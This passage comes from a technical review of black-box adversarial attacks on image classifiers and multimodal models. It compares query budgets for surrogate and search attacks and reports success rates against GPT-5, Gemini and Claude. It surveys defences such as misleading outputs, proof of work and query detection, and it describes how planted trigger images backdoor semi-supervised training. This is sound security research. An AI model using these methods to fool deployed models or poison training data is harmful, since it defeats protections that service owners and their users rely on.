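A trained surrogate needs queries only during training, while a search needs them for every image. If training takes Q queries and a search takes q per image, the surrogate uses fewer queries in total once the number of images exceeds Q/q. *SemiAdv* used up to 1,600 queries, and *Contract And Conquer*, from March 2026, allowed about 500 per image in its ImageNet tests. With these figures, Q/q is 3.2, so the surrogate uses fewer queries from the fourth image on.

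| Queries per image in the search | A 1,600-query surrogate is cheaper from |
|---|---|
| 100 | the 17th image |
| 300 | the 6th image |
| 500 | the 4th image |
| 1,000 | the 2nd image |

This calculation assumes that both attacks succeed equally often. Park, Miller and McLaughlin (2024) tested HopSkipJump, which starts from a heavily altered image and moves it back towards the original, in *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack*. They counted a success only if the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) of the change was at most a tenth of the image's. Against a CIFAR-10 classifier, HopSkipJump succeeded on 33.2% of images with 500 queries each and 60.5% with 1,000. The 500-query rate works out to about 1,500 queries per success. *SemiAdv*'s surrogates averaged 84.26% on CIFAR-10, so they would need fewer queries per success once two or more images are attacked.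 The comparison is rough because the targets and the limits on changes were different.

The surrogate's success rate is fixed once it is trained, whereas a search can continue. An attacker can also use the surrogate first and search only where it fails. If 84% of examples transfer and a search takes 500 queries, each image needs one query to test the surrogate's example plus an average of 80 for searching, or 81 queries. For four images, training and attacking would take 1,924 queries, compared with 2,000 for searching alone. The actual total is probably higher, because images on which the surrogate fails may also be harder to fool by searching.

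### Combining a surrogate with queries

Suya and colleagues distinguish two kinds of hybrid attack. In one, the surrogate gives the search a better starting point or better directions to try. In the other, the target's outputs are used to improve the surrogates. *RobustBlack* (2024) describes an example of the second kind, BASES, which uses the target's outputs to adjust how much weight each of several surrogates gets.

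Park and colleagues' attack is of the first kind. It starts from an adversarial example built on a public pretrained network and follows that network's gradients until progress stalls, then switches to HopSkipJump's way of estimating the gradient. These are the success rates at different query limits per image:

| Target | Attack | 100 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | HopSkipJump | 1.2% | 9.7% | 33.2% | 60.5% |
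| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | With a surrogate | 38.4% | 52.1% | 66.1% | 82.0% |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet-B3 | HopSkipJump | 1.7% | 5.2% | 12.0% | 24.6% |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet-B3 | With a surrogate | 33.8% | 38.2% | 46.8% | 55.2% |

On both targets, the hybrid attack did better with 100 queries than HopSkipJump did with 500. But its surrogates were trained on the same dataset as the targets, and Jalwana and colleagues found that this makes transfer look easier than it would be for an attacker without that data. The surrogate also helped little against adversarially trained targets. With 1,000 queries, the hybrid attack succeeded 22.5% of the time against one such network and 31.9% against another, compared with 22.1% and 27.6% for HopSkipJump.

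Ma and colleagues' formula shows why even a mediocre surrogate can save so many queries. Suppose the surrogate's gradient has a cosine similarity of 0.14 with the target's, about the average that Zhang, Hu and colleagues measured between two ordinary CIFAR-10 networks. The surrogate provides this direction without querying the target, while a search would need about 95 queries to find an equally good one for a CIFAR-10 image and about 4,600 for a 224-by-224 colour image.

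A surrogate's gradient is sometimes badly wrong, so the attacker must decide how much to trust it. Ma and colleagues' simpler method gives the surrogate's direction the same weight as each random direction it tests. With 100 queries on the larger image, this raises the expected similarity only from 0.02 to 0.03, although the surrogate's direction alone would give 0.14. Their better method, Prior-OPT, uses slightly more queries to find out how useful each surrogate's direction is and weights it accordingly. They report that their approach needed fewer queries than 11 earlier methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

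An attacker could use a trained copy in the same role, but Park and colleagues simply assumed that a suitable pretrained network was available.

### How unequal assumptions mislead

One attack can look better than another only because the attacker had more information or resources. Suya and colleagues classify attacks by whether the attacker can query the target, how detailed the target's answers are, how many images the attacker has, and how closely those images resemble the target's training data. They also note whether the attacker has a pretrained network.

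Suya and colleagues' clearest example involves ODS-RGF, a published attack that searches using surrogates and soft labels. Its creators had compared it with Square Attack, a random search that uses no surrogate. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four surrogates in the simplest way. They built adversarial examples on the surrogates, tried them on the target, and ran Square Attack only on the images for which these failed.

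| Attack | Surrogates | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | None | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Four | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square Attack after transfer | Four | 100% | 117 |

ODS-RGF seemed to halve the number of queries, but once the older attack had the same help, it needed less than a tenth as many queries as ODS-RGF. Likewise, to show that semi-supervised training is worth the queries it uses, a study would have to give the competing search a surrogate too, and *SemiAdv* did not.

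The success of a search also depends heavily on what the black box returns. For attacks that target a specific wrong class, Suya and colleagues report a 20% success rate for the best hard-label search with 10,000 queries, and close to 100% for searches that see every class's probability.

Untargeted attacks can be so easy that success rates are not very informative. In one ImageNet test, Square Attack's first random change, made before it had received any answer from the target, fooled the target on about 35% of images. The ranking of attacks can also depend on computing time. Shukla and colleagues' Bayes attack beat a search called RayS when queries were few, but RayS succeeded much more often in the same amount of time.

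None of the 164 attacks in the 2023 review assumed that the attacker had plenty of images from a source that only partly resembled the target's training data. Suya and colleagues consider this perhaps the most realistic situation. It is also the situation in which an outsider would most likely train a surrogate.

### A surrogate trained for one image

*Contract And Conquer* trains a new surrogate for every image it attacks, so it loses the advantage of paying once. In return, it offers a mathematical guarantee of success under certain conditions. It works as follows:

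1. The attacker draws 10,000 images at random from a separate collection, keeps the 299 closest to the image under attack, and queries the target on them.
2. The attacker trains a small surrogate on the answers and builds an adversarial example on it, within a limit δ on the change to each pixel.
3. The attacker sends the example to the target. If surrogate and target give it the same wrong class, the attack has succeeded.
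4. Otherwise, the attacker adds the example and the target's answer to the training set and retrains the surrogate. The next search stays close to the failed example, within a fraction t of the distance between the last two examples.

The guarantee requires the surrogate to match the target on every queried image, with half the gap between its top two probabilities larger than a margin κ. The surrogate's probabilities must also change by no more than γ times the largest pixel change, and the attack on the surrogate must succeed in every round.

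Because the search region keeps shrinking, two successive examples eventually lie less than κ/γ apart. The surrogate's answer cannot change over so short a distance, so it gives both examples the same class. That class is wrong, because the newer example fools the surrogate. But the surrogate has been retrained to match the target on the older example, so the target must have misclassified that one already. The number of rounds this takes is at most about

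1 + ln(δγ/κ) / ln(1/t)

The last condition matters most. If the target classifies every image within the limit correctly, no adversarial example exists, and the attack on the surrogate must eventually fail too. The theorem therefore does not imply that every network can be fooled. The researchers argue that an attacker can check the conditions in practice and meet them by choosing and training the surrogate suitably.

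The guarantee may also need more rounds than the experiments allowed. The experiments used t = 0.99 and δ = 0.125. If γ were 10 and κ were 0.1, the bound would be about 250 rounds. With a limit of 500 queries, about 200 remain after the first step, enough for about 20 rounds when examples are tested in batches of ten. Retraining the surrogate on images near the one under attack is a likelier explanation for the results than the shrinking region.

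On 100 ImageNet photographs, with hard labels and a ResNet-50 target, *Contract And Conquer* always succeeded, using 488 queries on average. Two search attacks, HopSkipJump and GeoDA, also succeeded every time, averaging 500 and 525 queries. The test did not hold the attacks to the same limit on the final change to the image, so the size of that change is the useful comparison. The largest change to any pixel averaged 0.153 for *Contract And Conquer*, 0.180 for GeoDA and 0.361 for the better version of HopSkipJump. Even 0.153 is nearly five times the usual limit of 8/255. It also exceeds the 0.125 that the method was supposed to allow, perhaps because the researchers started from randomly shifted copies of each image.

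### Public networks as surrogates

An attacker can use a public network as the surrogate without querying the target, and it can be a very good surrogate if the target's developers started from it. Many developers take a public pretrained network, called a backbone, and fine-tune it for their own task. In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 352 classifiers from 21 families of backbones and tested about 20,000 pairings of surrogate and target.

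Their simplest attack used only the backbone. It altered each image to move the backbone's internal representation away from that of the original, without using class labels or the target's outputs. This worked better than a query-based attack and nearly as well as a white-box attack. Knowing the backbone's weights was about as useful as knowing everything else about how the developers had built the target. An attacker who can identify the backbone therefore has little reason to train a surrogate, but a company may not reveal which backbone it used.

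Public networks have also worked against commercial multimodal models, which take in images and answer in text. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, a study from October 2026, tested several attacks built on public image and image-text networks. Each attack tried to make the model describe one picture as though it were another, with a limit of 16/255. The table gives success rates on 100 pairs of pictures:

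| Attack | Queries per image | GPT-5 | Gemini-3.5-Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 0 | 96% | 81% | 9% |
| FOA-Attack | 0 | 92% | 84% | 20% |
| VISTA-Proxy | 0 | 93% | 81% | 64% |
| VISTA-Victim | 121 | 97% | 85% | 70% |

The two VISTA attacks are the study's own. Querying the target added only four to six points, which could be chance with 100 pairs.

The researchers measured success by having the attacked model describe both the altered picture and the target picture it was meant to resemble. An automatic scorer rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, with 0.3 as the threshold for success. People agreed with the scorer on 93.7% of 300 samples. The threshold is fairly lenient, though. M-Attack's 96% success rate on GPT-5 includes many partial matches, since only 24% of the descriptions mentioned or implied all three keywords for the target picture.

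*One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), published a month earlier, required a score above 0.5 to count an attack as a success. By that measure, M-Attack succeeded 29.1% of the time on GPT 5.4, 38.2% on Gemini 3.1 and 42.8% on Claude 4.6. The stricter threshold may explain the lower figures for GPT and Gemini, but not why M-Attack did much better against Claude than in the other study. The studies also used different pictures, surrogates and, at least for GPT and Gemini, model versions. It is therefore unclear whether Claude is especially hard to fool.

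Nie and colleagues' own attack used the same three public networks as M-Attack and reached 77.2%, 80.9% and 81.6% on the same three models. Its average rate across six commercial models fell from 81.4% to 47.7% when the permitted change was halved from 16/255 to 8/255.

Neither study compared these attacks with a surrogate trained on the target's outputs. Such a surrogate would be harder to build for these models than for a classifier, because their output is free text rather than a label from a fixed list. Public image-text networks already work well as surrogates without any queries to the target, so a trained one would have to be considerably better to be worth training.

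### Where a trained surrogate still has a use

A trained surrogate is the better choice against a specialised classifier with no public equivalent, when the attacker has many images to alter and a large pool of similar unlabelled ones. Suya and colleagues point out that pretrained networks may be unavailable outside image classification, especially in security-critical fields. For one or two images, a query-based search usually takes less work than training a surrogate. For classifiers of everyday objects, an attacker can craft adversarial examples on a public network and search only when those fail.

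A trained surrogate may also attract less attention than a search, because the attacker can make most queries with unrelated, unaltered images before attacking anything.

There is little direct evidence on attacks against specialised classifiers. *SemiAdv* reports high success rates for digits, clothing and everyday objects, for which public networks or datasets are easy to find.

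## What can the target's owner do about it?

The owner can change the target's answers, make queries more expensive, look for suspicious queries, or train the target to resist adversarial examples. Most defences against copying are meant to stop attackers who need detailed answers, enormous numbers of queries or strange-looking images. An attacker can train a semi-supervised surrogate with a few hundred or a few thousand hard labels for ordinary photographs, so these defences do little against it. Making the target robust is more promising because it works directly against the adversarial examples.

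### Less informative answers

The owner can withhold the probabilities and return only the top class, but honest customers then can't tell whether a diagnosis was 51% or 99% certain. *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations* (Lee, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) proposes returning misleading probabilities instead, while leaving the top class unchanged. In the paper's tests, this lowered the surrogate's accuracy by at least 20% or forced the attacker to make up to 64 times as many queries.

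Their defence makes the probabilities useless, so the attacker has to rely on hard labels. Sanyal and colleagues point out that such defences fail against an attacker who already uses only hard labels. The attack in *SemiAdv* uses only hard labels, so the defence would not weaken it.

Rounding the probabilities has even less effect. Google's emotion classifier returns one of five phrases, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", instead of a number. Liang and colleagues imitated this on Amazon's service and Face++ by replacing each probability with the midpoint of an interval, so that anything from 0.5 to 0.7 became 0.6. Across four sets of faces, fidelity to Amazon's service fell by an average of 1.7 percentage points. Fidelity to Face++ fell by an average of 0.25 points, though it rose slightly on two of the sets.

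The test apparently used ordinary training on soft labels, not MixMatch. If an attacker uses hard labels, rounding matters only when the probabilities of the two most likely classes round to the same value.

### Wrong answers

To affect a hard-label attacker, the owner has to return the wrong class for some queries, and honest customers may receive some of those wrong answers. *D-ADD* (2025) notes that defences which alter answers indiscriminately must therefore keep the alterations weak, which limits the protection.

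The usual solution is to mislead only suspicious customers. The defence in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2019) returns a misleading answer when the target's confidence is low, because confidence tends to be lower on an attacker's proxy data than on honest customers' images. Shafran and colleagues' altered target worked on the same principle. Stricter confidence thresholds reduce the target's accuracy more. In a CIFAR-10 test in *Black-Box Dissector*, three increasingly strict thresholds lowered accuracy from 91.56% to 91.23%, 89.10% and 85.14%.

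This defence explicitly assumes that the attacker has few images like the target's training data. That assumption is false for an attacker whose unlabelled pool closely resembles the training data. *T2S* (2026) observes that defences of this type usually make the same assumption, and that identifying malicious queries is difficult in practice.

Raj and colleagues tested Adaptive Misinformation and two other defences on a version of their gallbladder classifier. Maximum Angular Deviation changes the target's probabilities so that a surrogate trained on them follows a gradient as far as possible from the correct one. Gradient Redirection also tries to steer the surrogate's training. The table gives accuracy:

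| Network | No defence | Maximum Angular Deviation | Adaptive Misinformation | Gradient Redirection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 89.34% | 80.32% | 88.52% | 86.88% |
| Surrogate, random queries | 75.40% | 78.68% | 62.29% | 69.67% |
| Surrogate, entropy rule | 74.59% | 64.75% | 65.57% | 75.40% |
| Surrogate, K-center rule | 70.49% | 72.13% | 72.95% | 79.50% |

No defence lowered the accuracy of all three surrogates, and in five of the nine cases the surrogate became more accurate. The percentages are again consistent with a test set of 122 images, so the smaller changes could be due to chance. These surrogates trained only on the queried frames, and Raj and colleagues did not repeat the test with QueryWise.

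*Black-Box Dissector* reports that its attack, which uses pseudo-labels, withstood Adaptive Misinformation and prediction poisoning (the approach behind Maximum Angular Deviation) better than rival attacks did. The pseudo-labels made a large difference, presumably because the surrogate creates them, so the target cannot falsify them.

In 2025, Oliynyk and colleagues concluded that no current preventive defence protects an image classifier from an attacker who uses only labels. They considered only defences that an honest customer would hardly notice, which left about 99% of the target's answers unchanged. If 1% of answers are wrong, an attacker who collects 250 labels can expect two or three wrong ones. Pseudo-labelling could spread those mistakes to similar images, but none of these studies measured whether it does.

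### A defence tested against MixMatch

*Pareto-Secure Machine Learning (PSML)* (Sanyal, Hung and colleagues, 2023) tests a defence against copying with MixMatch. The defence suits a service that runs several networks, some fast and some accurate. Customers state the lowest accuracy and longest delay they will accept, and the service picks a network that meets both. An attacker who wants to copy one network may therefore receive labels from several.

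The researchers built such a service from 12 CIFAR-10 classifiers and gave the attacker 4,000 queries. The attacker could spend about 400 of these working out which requirements select the target. The defence adds random noise to every customer's stated requirements, so the service sometimes picks a different network. The table gives the surrogate's accuracy first and then its fidelity:

| Situation | Medium-sized target | Largest target |
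|---|---|---|
| The target answers every query | 88.98% / 78.48% | 92.00% / 87.13% |
| Attacker does not know how to select the target | 72.96% / 70.30% | 81.04% / 79.84% |
| Attacker knows how to select it | 87.52% / 78.01% | 91.35% / 87.13% |
| Same, with moderate noise | 85.05% / 77.00% | 90.81% / 86.85% |
| Same, with strong noise | 77.70% / 73.19% | 90.88% / 86.74% |

The surrogates of the medium-sized target matched the correct labels more often than they matched the target's predictions, because the researchers had deliberately undertrained that target and MixMatch corrected many of its mistakes.

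Strong noise lowered fidelity to the medium-sized target by 4.8 points. Moderate noise lowered it by only one point, but the paper recommends this setting because the service still meets customers' requirements on more than 80% of queries. That is little protection for failing up to a fifth of requests. The largest and most accurate target gained almost no protection at either setting because the networks that answered in its place were often accurate too.

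### Making queries expensive

Query limits and per-query charges work best against attacks that need many queries. At a hypothetical price of a tenth of a cent per query, the 20 million queries in the hard-label *DaST* experiment would cost $20,000, while the 1,600 in *SemiAdv* would cost $1.60. A limit low enough to stop the *SemiAdv* attack would also stop many ordinary customers.

Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, tried to make attackers spend more computing time than honest customers. Before releasing an answer, the server sends a string of characters, and the customer's computer has to find an ending for it. A standard function called a hash turns the completed string into a number, which must begin with *k* zeros in binary. Finding such an ending takes 2ᵏ attempts on average, and each extra zero doubles that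 number, but the server can check an ending with a single hash.

The server sets the difficulty by estimating how much information each customer has extracted. The owner trains 50 to 250 extra networks on the target's training data, and these vote on every query. The answer reveals little if nearly all of them vote "cat", and more if the vote is split. The server adds up these estimates for each customer and compares the total with what an honest customer would have reached after the same number of queries. The required time grows as 1.0075ˣ, where *x* is the difference between the two totals, so raising *x* from 100 to 1,000 multiplies the time by more than 800.

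The experiments on CIFAR-10 included a MixMatch attacker:

| Customer | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Surrogate's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest customer | 9,000 | 148.3 s | 182.4 s | 66.0% |
| MixMatch attacker | 8,000 | 131.8 s | 163 s | 92.2% |
| Attacker with CIFAR-100 images | 9,000 | 148.3 s | 23,921 s | 64.2% |
| Attacker with generated images | 20 million | 322,000 s | 2,950,000 s | 88.0% |

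The fidelity in the first row is for a surrogate trained in the ordinary way on the answers the honest customer received. The puzzles made the MixMatch attacker wait 24% longer and the honest customer 23% longer. On SVHN, both waited about 3% longer. The delays were similar because, in the experiment, both sent randomly chosen images of the kind the target classifies. The estimated information per query was 2.80 for the attacker and 2.79 for the honest customer, so the server had no basis for giving the attacker harder puzzles.

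Proof of work might still hinder a semi-supervised attacker who has only proxy data. The amount of work required depends on the images the attacker sends and not on how they train the surrogate, so the third row is a better guide to that case. The delay there was 160-fold but came to less than seven hours of computing. Honest customers with unusual images would presumably have to do a lot of work too.

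### Looking for suspicious queries

PRADA, a detector from 2019, measures the distances between a customer's queries. According to Dziedzic and colleagues, it assumes that the distances between an honest customer's queries follow a bell curve. An attack like that of Papernot and colleagues produces distances that don't fit the curve, because it makes new queries by slightly altering old ones. Sanyal, Hung and colleagues point out that the MixMatch attack doesn't do this, since it sends only unaltered natural images. *DiMEx* (2026) describes the same weakness for generated images that look natural, and proposes examining how a customer's queries change over time.

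Flagging out-of-place images does not solve the problem either. Oliynyk and colleagues argue that a detector should not usually flag images like those the service is meant to classify, because false alarms would harm honest customers.

Newer detectors look for attackers who search for an adversarial example by querying the target. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, June 2026) describes one that works in two stages. The first finds groups of queries that share very similar patches. This alone would also flag a security camera, which sends many nearly identical frames, so the second stage checks whether the target's probabilities for successive queries are correlated. A search produces this correlation because the attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers. The researchers expect that camera footage will not produce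 it.

The detector found up to 100% of the attacks, with a false positive rate of at most 6%. Earlier detectors found 97%, with a false positive rate of 42%. Even a 6% false positive rate could be a serious burden on a service with many honest customers, especially if the service bans flagged accounts.

Such detectors rely on the attacker sending a long run of similar queries, each based on the answers to earlier ones. A few hundred different photographs, picked at random and sent once each, show neither pattern. The paper excludes surrogate attacks on the grounds that they require data closely resembling the target's training set and a lot of computing. The detector could still be useful against hybrid attacks, because when a transferred example fails, the attacker starts a search that produces the pattern it detects.

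### Planting images in the unlabelled pool

Semi-supervised training is itself vulnerable because nobody inspects the unlabelled images. In *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data*, Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr (2022) showed that someone who contributes a few altered images can plant a "backdoor" in the resulting network. A backdoored network classifies ordinary images correctly but assigns a chosen class to any image that contains a particular pattern, called the trigger.

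Suppose the chosen class is "cat". The saboteur overlays a repeating grid on some photographs of cats and adds them to the pool. Once the network's confidence in these images passes the threshold, they receive the correct pseudo-label, and the network trains on strongly augmented versions of them. Masking a patch does not remove the grid, because it covers the whole image. The grid is also easier to learn than the features of a cat, so the network learns to associate it with "cat" and then classifies a dog with the grid over it as a cat.

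When altered images made up 0.2% of the training data (100 of 50,000), the trigger worked on more than 80% of test images in most combinations of dataset and training method, including FixMatch. Five existing backdoor defences failed to prevent this.

Connor and Emanuele (2022), in *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning*, studied how pseudo-labels affect the success of backdoor attacks. They altered the planted images to make their contents harder to recognise, which encourages the network to rely on the trigger. Too much alteration scatters the pseudo-labels across other classes, and images with low-confidence predictions have no effect. Their simple attacks on FixMatch reached average success rates of up to 96.9%.

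In principle, a target's owner could use this against an attacker by planting images where the attacker is likely to collect them. Neither paper tests this as a defence against surrogates, and there appears to be no other published test. A backdoor might reduce transfer by making the surrogate's gradients point towards the trigger, which would have no effect on the target. But it might also do nothing, because a backdoored network still behaves normally on images without the trigger. The owner would also have to guess which images the attacker will collect, and the planted images could damage the work of anyone else who trains on them.

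### Making the target robust

The remaining option is to let the attacker build a surrogate but make the target resist the adversarial examples. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, a study from July 2026, measured how much adversarial training helps. They used 500 photographs that every network classified correctly and let each pixel change by up to 4/255. These are the success rates of examples built on an ordinary ResNet-50 with PGD and with OPS, an attack designed for transfer:

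| Target | PGD | OPS |
|---|---|---|
| The same ResNet-50 | 100% | 96.4% |
| Three other ordinary networks, average | 2.8% | 14.3% |
| A robust ResNet-50 | 0.4% | 2.2% |

The robust target was much harder to fool, but the 0.4% figure overstates the benefit because, at such a small limit, PGD rarely transferred to ordinary networks either. The OPS results are more informative. Awad and colleagues' experiments with a limit of 16/255 showed that robust targets are less secure against larger changes.

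Honest customers also pay for robustness, since the robust targets in those experiments were less accurate on unaltered images than the ordinary ones.

Robust networks also tend to share weaknesses. Wang, Zheng and colleagues mapped which pixels each network's loss was sensitive to, and in which direction. The maps of different ordinary networks had almost nothing in common, while those of robust networks were consistently similar. Robust networks seem to respond mainly to the object in the picture, so they remain sensitive in the same places. When both surrogate and target were robust, PGD succeeded 5.8% of the time on average, ranging from 1.4% to 13.6%. This fits the earlier evidence that robust surrogates work better against robust targets. A public robust network could therefore help an attacker fool a private one, although these success rates are low.

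The problem was far worse for purifiers, which try to remove adversarial changes before an image reaches the classifier. Some blur or compress the image, while others add noise and use an image generator to remove it. Across eight purifiers, ordinary PGD examples succeeded 16% of the time on average, while examples built to survive one public purifier succeeded 79% of the time. However, the attacker in this test had the exact classifier behind the purifier, and someone with only an imperfect copy would probably do worse. The purifiers also made the classifier misclassify 2% to 13% of the unaltered images it had previously got right.

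None of these experiments used a surrogate trained on the target's answers. Training on the target's labels for ordinary photographs probably would not make a surrogate robust, so the results for ordinary surrogates are the closest guide. Wang, Zheng and colleagues recommend that developers design defences whose weaknesses differ, as well as making each one strong.

### Identifying a copy afterwards

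An owner can also try to prove that someone else's network is a copy. With watermarking, the owner trains the target to give unusual answers to certain inputs, in the hope that a copy will inherit them. With fingerprinting, the owner leaves the target unchanged and compares its answers with the suspect network's on selected inputs. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) describes a recent example that uses diagnostic questions to test whether one language model derives from another.

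Zhao and colleagues class both methods as attribution after the fact. The methods may help an owner sue a competitor who sells a stolen model, but they cannot stop adversarial examples. Dziedzic and colleagues add that the owner needs at least partial access to the copy, which the owner can't get if the attacker keeps it secret. An attacker who wants only adversarial examples has no reason to release the surrogate.

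Semi-supervised surrogates may also be harder to identify than other copies. A fingerprint is most convincing when it uses answers that an independently trained network would not give, such as the target's mistakes. Jagielski and colleagues' MixMatch surrogate copied only some of those mistakes.
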